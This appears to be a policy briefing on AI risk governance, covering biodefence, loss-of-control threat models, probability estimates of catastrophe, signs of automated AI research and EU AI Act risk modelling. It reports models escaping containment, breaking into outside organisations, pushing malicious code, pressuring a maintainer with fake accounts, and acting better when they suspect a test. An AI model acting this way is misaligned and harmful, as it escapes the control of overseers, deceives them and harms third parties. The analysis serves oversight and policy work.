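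The case for biodefence research is stronger because vaccines, better air filtration and early detection of outbreaks also work against natural disease. The UK's risk register puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5–25% over five years. Over the same period, the experts' estimates for a human-caused epidemic come to about 1.5% (0.3% a year), or about 7% with more capable AI (1.5% a year). The definitions differ, but even a government that thought AI would add nothing to the risk would have good reason to pay for most of this work. Biodefence also helps against attacks by states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. The analysis concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme.

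More trials would be the best use of research money. The most useful ones would test current models with several hundred novices and a separate group of trained biologists, under the same kind of ethical and security review as the first trial. They would also have to be run and published faster. Hong and colleagues finished their eight-week trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and developers had released two new models before the trial ended.

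Rules on AI developers need evidence about AI itself, and the amount needed depends on the rule. The CB-1 findings and the results on computer-based tasks justify requiring developers to test for biological uplift, share the results with officials and show how well their safeguards work. They do not justify banning the release of open-weight models above some level of ability, because a ban would seriously hamper legitimate research and the only large laboratory trial found no significant uplift on its main measure.

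A government could decide now what evidence would change its policy. For example, it might agree to restrict open-weight releases if a repeated trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it, the result that led forecasters to double their estimate of the risk. It would have to run the trial on the best closed models to get the result before open models could help novices as much.

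## Loss of control and automated AI research

In the cyber and biological threat models, a person sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier. Loss of control can happen without such a person, if an AI system pursues an aim that its developer did not intend and people cannot stop it. A related worry is that AI systems may do so much of the research on their own successors that progress speeds up and dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Strictly, both are risk models, and they become threat models only if the AI system itself counts as the adversary.

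| Chain | Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A system can plan and carry out long tasks by itself | Observed |
| | It takes harmful actions that nobody asked for | Observed in training and tests |
| | It gets past its developer's safeguards | Observed, for a limited time |
| | It runs where its developer cannot shut it down | Extrapolated |
| | People lose control permanently | Disputed |
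| Rapid research | AI does a growing share of AI research | Observed |
| | Researchers get more done | Reported by developers; size uncertain |
| | AI abilities improve faster | Observed on some measures; cause disputed |
| | Oversight and defences fall behind | Extrapolated from single jumps, such as Claude Mythos |
| | Serious harm follows | Extrapolated |

The chains can also reinforce each other. If developers let AI systems build and oversee new models, a system with the wrong aims could weaken the safeguards on its successors.

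### The incidents of July 2026

Until this year, the evidence for the second and third steps towards loss of control came mostly from argument and laboratory demonstrations. In July, during training and internal testing at OpenAI, copies of unreleased models worked together to escape the isolated environment meant to contain them. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, they took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and broke into several outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Once OpenAI found out, it could cut the models off because they were still running on its own servers. Anthropic then checked its records and found three similar incidents.

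The UK's AI Security Institute had a smaller incident the same month, which it analysed in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. The model therefore seems unlikely to have attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary.

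These incidents show that models can take harmful actions nobody requested, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Nobody has published the number of comparable training runs and tests that passed without trouble. The incidents also show that a developer's ability to stop a model depends heavily on where it runs. Developers can switch off a model on their own servers, but a model that had copied itself to rented computers elsewhere could operate for weeks before anyone found every copy.

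Officials might easily have missed the OpenAI incident. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required the company to disclose it. Officials would need a reliable way to learn of such incidents before they could apply any rules for escalating them.

### Multiplying six conditions

Some researchers have estimated probabilities for the whole chain, including the steps that nobody has observed. The best-known attempt, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists six conditions and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

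| Condition, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as hacking or research, make plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
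| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Low and high guesses for each condition moved the result between roughly 1% and 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

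A list like this shows which estimates new evidence would change. For example, a reader who thinks today's systems already meet the first two conditions can set both probabilities to 100%, which raises the result from 5% to about 10% if the other figures stay the same.

The July incidents, examples of what Carlsmith calls "warning shots", are harder to factor into the estimate because they affect two of its conditions in opposite directions. They suggest that safe systems are hard to build, but they may also frighten people into preventing a larger failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that they raise the third probability from 40% to 60% and lower the fourth from 65% to 50%. The total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.9%. An official who watched only the total would conclude that little had changed, even though there would now be much better reason to fund safety research.

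Carlsmith also warns against relying on warning shots. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw but not its cause, and a more capable system is better at predicting which actions people will detect. A fall in incidents could therefore mean either that safety has improved or that the systems have learned to avoid getting caught.

### How the choice of steps changes the answer

A cautious forecaster who never gives an uncertain step more than 80% will give a catastrophe that requires three such steps at most a 51% chance. Splitting the same story into six steps lowers that maximum to 26%, and splitting it into ten lowers it to 11%. If the forecaster is instead told that survival requires six separate things to go right, the same 80% limit allows at most a 26% chance of survival, so the chance of catastrophe is at least 74%.

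Carlsmith recognised this problem and tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. The list also leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as power-seeking by systems that lack one of the listed abilities, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound.

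*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the report's structure pushes readers towards low estimates of risk, because it asks how the world might fall into catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. The report's framing fits better if governments and companies usually correct their mistakes, since catastrophe would then take a long run of failures. But if many developers are racing and any one of them could cause disaster, avoiding it would take a long run of successes, and the reviewer's framing fits better.

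*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model and added estimates from expert reviewers. The median of the reviewers' own overall estimates was 9.15%, though a few reviewers rejected the list of conditions and gave no overall estimate. One version of the model fits a separate distribution to the reviewers' answers for each condition and multiplies the distributions. Half of the combined distribution lies below 1%, and a tenth lies above 15%. Part of the gap between this result and the reviewers' own estimates may come from treating the answers as independent, since a reviewer who is pessimistic about one condition may well be pessimistic about the others.

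Uncertainty also widens the gap between the median and the mean. Suppose two conditions are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with a median of 9% and a mean of 25%. When the model adds increasing uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moves. With the survival framing, the same uncertainty raises the median risk. A minister who wants to know the expected harm needs the mean, and should question any briefing that reports a lower risk because experts are less certain.

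### A bow-tie with barriers

A model posted in June 2026 borrows more directly from the nuclear industry. It joins a fault tree to an event tree in a bow-tie diagram, with the loss of human control over an advanced AI system by 2070 at the centre. Six threats lead to that event, each with two or three barriers in the way, and six consequences follow from it, with further barriers that might limit the damage.

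For each of six threats, the model multiplies the chance that the threat arises by the chance that every barrier fails, then adds the results.

| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance all barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| A system gathers power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| A system hides its real aims | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
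| A system's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| A system defeats its off-switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People turn a well-behaved system into a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

These central values add up to about 12%. In a Monte Carlo simulation of 1,000 runs, the median chance of losing control was 12.8%, and 90% of the runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That range is far too narrow. The simulation draws each of the 23 inputs separately, so high values for some usually cancel low values for others, but errors would not cancel this way if the sources were wrong in the same direction. When the modellers' own sensitivity test moved the six starting probabilities together to their low or high ends, the results ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%.

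The model also assumes that barriers fail independently, but the history of reactor accidents gives good reason to doubt this. A system able to deceive its developers might defeat monitoring, safety training and testing at once. If the barriers against each threat fail together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the same central values give about 38%, three times the published result.

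The model's inputs are mostly judgements. According to its notes, the authors often found no direct figure in the literature and inferred one, in many cases from Carlsmith. So the model's results match earlier expert estimates partly because some of its inputs are based on them.

The model's expected severity if control is lost is 1.85 on a ten-point scale. This score is the basis for the conclusion that the later barriers would prevent most of the harm. But the model's inputs give roughly that score only if they are multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control, which should be left out of a score for what happens after control is lost. Without it, the formula gives about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds six consequences together. The score therefore doesn't support the idea that a loss of control would be mild.

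Even the ranking of barriers may partly reflect how the diagram is drawn. Better techniques for making AI systems follow human intentions changed the result by about 10.5% in either direction, compared with 4% for limits on who can use advanced AI. But the diagram places those techniques in the path of three threats and the access limits in the path of only one. The bow-tie is still a useful checklist because it prompts officials to consider what they would do after losing control as well as how to prevent it.

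### Thresholds without probabilities

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written by twenty specialists from a 2025 workshop, describes how automated research could go wrong and what developers should have in place before that happens. It does not estimate probabilities.

Their first threshold is reached when AI agents automate most research and engineering inside a company. A company meets it if giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. By then, AI agents might falsify safety experiments or use the company's computers for unauthorised work. Developers should therefore understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect serious misuse of computing power.

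AI agents would cross the second threshold if, within about a year, they could improve themselves or other systems enough to cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to make these improvements with help from only a handful of people and with less than 100 times the computing power used to train a leading model. At that speed, governments might learn of new dangers too late, and a stolen model might keep improving after the theft. Clymer and colleagues want developers to report such dangers quickly to their home governments and to protect their models against very well-resourced thieves.

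This is more useful than a single probability for someone deciding what to build, because it pairs each danger with a safeguard. But a government could not use these thresholds to decide when to act. Clymer and colleagues call them communication tools, "not triggers for action", and propose no metric for the second threshold. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so waiting until a threshold has clearly been crossed would leave no time to prepare them.

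Carlsmith's list helps show where people disagree, the bow-tie helps find missing defences, and the workshop's thresholds help set deadlines for preparation. None of the three gives a probability precise enough for a regulator to enforce as a risk threshold.

### Is AI research speeding up?

Progress toward the first threshold should be measurable, at least in principle. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code AI agents write, how long a task they can complete, and how helpful technical staff find them.

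Each of these can mislead. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. A researcher whose work appears in METR's *Notes* estimated that this implied a productivity gain of more than two times but far less than eight. According to another note, maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of about four times, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, and about two times, from METR's own research. Both sources urged great caution. A controlled experiment would be better, but METR considers an accurate one very difficult to run.

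Estimates also differ on how quickly the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing. IFP uses METR's long-run estimate that it doubles every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months. Going from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a month would take about 31 months at the slower rate and about 15 at the faster one.

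In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure that outsiders rarely see. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI used text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the number of likely continuations that a model in effect chooses between was shrinking by about 2% a year before February and is now shrinking by about 14% a year.

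Sceptics accept the numbers but doubt that automated research explains them. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, along with more computing power. Two years at the old rate would account for a fall of only 0.044, whereas nine months at the new rate comes to 0.117. The rest would have to come from the extra computing power or from progress having been held back before, both of which are plausible. If gw is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

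In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another sceptic looks at a combined index of benchmark scores. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI coding agents had caused Anthropic's jump, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again, but each company's rate jumped only once. Anthropic may simply have made the same training improvement later.

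Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is consistent with that view. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. By August, according to IFP, Anthropic's index showed a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, which matter more for automated research, while mathematics influences Epoch AI's more.

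Progress has sped up on several measures, but nobody has shown that AI's own research is the main cause. A better training method might raise the pace once, while a feedback loop would keep raising it. Officials should therefore look for repeated increases, at the same company, that new training methods and extra computing power cannot explain. This requires data from inside the company.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete basis for limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o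 and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

### When a model recognises the test

Evidence about a model's intentions is also weaker because the model, unlike a pump or a valve, may realise that someone is testing it. METR researchers examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. They reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

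A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and an unsafe model that does not recognise the test passes 30% of the time. If unsafe models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 7%. If they recognise it in 80% of cases, and then behave as well as a safe model, a pass lowers the chance only to 18%, so it is almost no evidence of safety. A failure would still raise the chance to 47%.

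Bad behaviour in a test therefore remains a useful warning, while good behaviour becomes weak reassurance. After the July incident, the UK's AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave better when they suspect that someone is watching. (Noticing a test does not prove that a model would act differently without one.)

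More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, but records of what models do in real work and tests built from real tasks are harder to dismiss. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, using real-world effects and internal information alongside test results. A government that relied on such assessments would need developers to keep good records and let outsiders see them.

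### What the Institute for Progress recommends

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP examined their case and found the evidence for growing automation fairly good, but the evidence on acceleration and risk much weaker. It still thought some preparation worthwhile, and made 23 recommendations. IFP groups them by policy area. Sorted by what they would provide, they look like this:

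| Purpose | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Companies publish data on automated research (1); Congress requires reports on risk management and incidents, and protects whistleblowers (2); the government's AI testing centre gets more staff and money (3); intelligence agencies track foreign AI development (5) and large computing sites (12); officials keep track of chip sales (18) |
| Research | A consortium to develop verification (7), with shared hardware (8), prizes (9), a pilot data centre (10) and federal research programmes (11) |
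| Readiness | Clear roles for agencies (4); guidelines for rapid progress (6); stronger cyber (13) and biological (14) defences; tighter controls on chipmaking equipment (15) and chips (16); action against copying of American models (17); better protection of models from theft (19); more electricity (20) and data centres (21); talks with China (22) and other countries (23) |

The six measurement proposals follow most directly from the gaps in the threat models. IFP wants companies to disclose how much research they delegate to AI, how often people check it, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It would leave most of this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal duties mainly for risk management and incidents. This is cautious, but it leaves officials dependent on companies for the figures that would reveal a feedback loop. IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation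 (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, to receive at least $84 million a year and place staff inside the companies. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could supply some of the same information.

The research proposals would prepare ways to verify compliance with any future international agreement. Whether to make such an agreement depends on more than this threat model. Many of the readiness proposals, such as the cyber and biological defences, would be worth having even if AI research were never fully automated.

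The case for extending America's lead over China is more doubtful. IFP estimates the lead at about eight months and thinks chip controls and other measures might extend it to more than two years, giving American companies time to be careful. But none of the 23 recommendations would require them to use the time that way. More electricity and data centres could also speed up the research that IFP worries about.

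IFP does not think the evidence yet justifies slowing automated research. It wants CAISI to agree on risk thresholds with companies and outside experts in advance. Crossing one would lead officials to consider moving researchers and computing power out of automated AI research and into safety work, defences and wider use of existing AI. IFP offers four kinds of threshold as illustrations only:

- AI models improve faster than a set rate.
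- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- An AI system designs and makes an effective biological weapon for less than a set cost.
- Incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions cause more than a set amount of harm.

The last three triggers would come late. By the time an AI system had broken common encryption or made a weapon, the ability would already exist, and a threshold based on harm would trigger action only after the harm had occurred. A limit on the rate of improvement could give earlier warning, but the dispute over pretraining loss shows how hard it would be to agree on how to measure that rate.

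IFP notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, which is fifteen months away. If the workshop was right that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, a trigger set at full automation would come too late even if OpenAI missed its goal by six months. CAISI would do better to tie the first response to a sign of partial automation, such as a company letting AI agents run most of its experiments without human review. That response could be modest, such as requiring the company to give examiners access and show that it can shut its agents down.

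## The EU's requirement that developers model systemic risks

IFP would let American companies choose whether to disclose most of what they know about automated research. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand that developers show how they have done so.

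### Which models are in scope

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

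Koessler and colleagues think a compute threshold of this kind works best as a first filter. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will need, so officials can identify a model long before anyone can test it. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to the harm it might cause.

A fixed threshold also catches more models as computing gets cheaper. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold, letting companies contest the presumption quickly, or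 taking capabilities into account.

### From a list of risks to a decision

The Act requires developers of models in scope to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it leaves the method open. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. Its signatories commit to building a risk model to meet the Act's requirement to assess risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must satisfy the AI Office some other way. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

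A signatory starts by identifying risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for other risks, such as those to democratic processes. These other risks count as systemic if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

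For each risk, the developer writes "systemic risk scenarios" in which it might materialise. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number and level of detail but sets no minimum, so one developer might model a single kind of biological attack and another ten.

The next step is systemic risk modelling, which the glossary defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" to harm. Many people call this threat modelling, but the drafters avoided the term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and draw on their scenarios, model tests and other evidence, such as incident records or expert interviews. The Code does not specify a method, and the field is too young to have an agreed one. SaferAI's cyber risk models are among the most detailed public examples.

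The developer next estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can express the result as a probability distribution, a matrix of bands or a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer compares the model with "systemic risk tiers" that it has defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The definitions can include estimates of risk but do not have to, so a risk tier is usually a capability threshold. The developer must also consider its estimates of probability and severity when making the decision, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give them.

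The developer must also leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests understated what the model can do. It may proceed only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold back or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable. But they must set their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust them to suit a particular release. They can still update the criteria if they record how and why, so a company under pressure might loosen them between releases. The AI Office would at least see the change, because it gets the unredacted text within five business days.

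Two other requirements bear on the timing of government action. A developer must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, and explain its assumptions. Its report on each model must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Officials could use the estimate to judge whether a new rule would take effect in time, and could use the conditions as triggers for government action.

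### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, according to the legal newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission adopted detailed procedures for such evaluations on 20 July, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

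The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

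The incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become the first test of these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office had sent questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

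Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Under the Code, developers should manage risk throughout development, but they must complete a full assessment only before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI models that escaped were unreleased. By 5 December the AI Office had not opened a formal case, but it might do so that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

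The quality of a developer's risk model is harder to check than whether the developer has one. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the enforcement team started with 38 people, about one for each company that received a request. The Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030.

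### From tolerated harm to a capability threshold

A developer that follows the Code can define a tier by capability and justify it without quantifying the harm it would allow. Koessler and colleagues would have someone first decide how much harm is tolerable. Analysts would then model the main pathways to harm and look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, given the planned safeguards.

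Here is an invented example. A government will tolerate €20 million a year in expected extra damage from ransomware gangs that use a particular AI model. Gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, and in a quarter of them they get past the safeguards and receive useful help. Each successful attack costs €1 million. In controlled trials, every additional hour in the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete raises an assisted attempt's chance of success by one percentage point. Each hour of capability therefore adds:

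2,000 × 0.25 × 0.01 × €1 million = €5 million a year

The limit of €20 million corresponds to a model that can complete four-hour tasks. The developer might start the tier at three hours to leave a safety margin. The result depends heavily on the other inputs.

| Change to the example | Capability threshold before the safety margin |
|---|---|
| None | 4 hours |
| Better safeguards, so that gangs get help in one attempt in ten | 10 hours |
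| Each successful attack costs €2 million | 2 hours |
| The €20 million must cover four kinds of attack, with an equal share for each | 1 hour |

If analysts have underestimated the cost of an attack by half, the right threshold is two hours instead of four. If task length keeps doubling every eight months, models would reach the two-hour threshold eight months sooner. The example relies on a relation between task length and attackers' success that nobody has yet measured.

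The last row shows why a limit must specify which dangers it covers. The American space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. It later replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which allows about the same total risk.

Deriving a capability threshold, even roughly, has advantages over choosing one by intuition. If developers express cyber and biological risks in the same units, they can see whether they are guarding heavily against the smaller danger. Setting a limit before the assessment also makes it harder to decide that whatever the assessment finds is acceptable. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict as well as too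 lax.

Koessler and colleagues nonetheless advise against basing the decision on risk estimates alone. There are too few past incidents to make the estimates reliable, and a developer that wants to release a model can exploit the uncertainty to produce a low figure. A general-purpose technology also has so many effects that a regulator must specify which ones the developer is responsible for.

Officials also cannot simply borrow a tolerable level of risk from another industry. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British threshold for unacceptable risk in transporting dangerous substances is a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 a year. The Swiss threshold for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion a year, 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but an official looking for a precedent for AI could use either figure.

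For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. If a model crossed one, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. The example supports their caution, because an automatic ban at four hours would depend on a figure that one wrong input could halve.

### What experts agreed on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), a joint project of GovAI, the OECD and Oxford University, asked experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part.

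| Statement, paraphrased | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
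| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should be based on compute. Company respondents leaned against using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, as the AI Act does (−0.17), while other respondents leaned in favour (0.79). Company respondents were also less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33 for the others).

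The experts rejected letting companies decide alone much more firmly than letting governments decide alone. They were neutral about governments setting outer limits and companies setting their own thresholds within them. They preferred panels that would also include academics, civil society and the people most affected. The Code is closer to the least popular option, companies deciding alone, because each developer chooses its own tiers, although the AI Office can now challenge them.

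The scores are two years old. Schuett and colleagues also concede that they never asked directly whether thresholds were desirable, so the survey may have implied that they were.

### Developers' knowledge and self-interest

A developer knows what its model can do, how people use it and how often its safeguards fail. Governments have intelligence on how many people want to attack, how capable they are and which targets are vulnerable. Neither can complete the risk model alone, but the Code gives the whole task to the developer, which has to estimate the number of attackers from public sources.

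The developer also has an interest in a low estimate. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure. This could introduce a different error, because cautious estimates for many separate steps can multiply to a very low probability, as with the lists of steps towards loss of control. The AI Office would therefore need to check how the developer had divided up the pathway, as well as who had estimated each step.

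As its own remedy, the Code normally requires independent evaluators to test the model too. A developer can do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Developers must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request.

These checks mostly cover the model's capabilities and safeguards. No comparable outside check applies to the number of attackers or the damage per attack, although an error in either could change a capability threshold substantially. Officials could publish ranges for the number of attempts and the damage per attack, and share more sensitive estimates in confidence. Developers would then have less room to choose convenient assumptions, but would still do the parts of the modelling they know best.

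### Could a regulator compare two reports?

Suppose one developer describes its model's cyber risk as "moderate", and another reports a 1–5% chance of damage between €100 million and €1 billion. Both formats satisfy the Code, but the AI Office could not tell which model was more dangerous. Comparing the developers' risk tiers would not show this either, because developers define tiers differently, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for biological weapons.

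The reports do contain much of the information needed for a comparison. Each must include the results of the risk modelling, explain how the tests worked, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. METR (2025) has also published a template for developers' safety frameworks, with headings ranging from risk identification to estimated timelines for reaching higher tiers. Common headings make answers easier to find, but two developers can still mean different things by the same answer.

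| Element | What the Code allows | What a common format would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Each developer chooses the number and detail | A few shared scenarios for each of the four compulsory risks, plus the developer's own |
| Estimate | A word, a matrix or a distribution | The chance of exceeding fixed numbers of deaths or euros, with a range |
| Period and place | Each developer's choice | One year, with harm in the EU and worldwide shown separately |
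| Baseline | Each developer's choice | An agreed date and list of existing models |
| Tiers | Each developer's own | Shared tiers, tied to the shared scenarios |

The baseline may be the hardest part to agree on. If three companies release equally capable models in the same month, each could measure its model against a world that already contains the other two. All three could then report almost no uplift, even if the three models together had greatly increased the risk.

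British safety law has a model for shared tiers that other industries have adopted. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below a lower limit needs no further action. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed favoured this arrangement for AI, with scores of about 0.9 or more for each part.

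A simpler proposal is a set of red lines that no AI system may cross. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed five, including a ban on systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause "serious financial losses". Companies could apply that rule consistently only if someone put a figure on "serious".

Standardising too early could do harm. If every developer used the AI Office's scenarios and attacker numbers, they would all repeat the Office's mistakes, and some might stop looking for dangers that its scenarios left out. That is a good reason for developers to keep their own scenarios alongside the shared ones.

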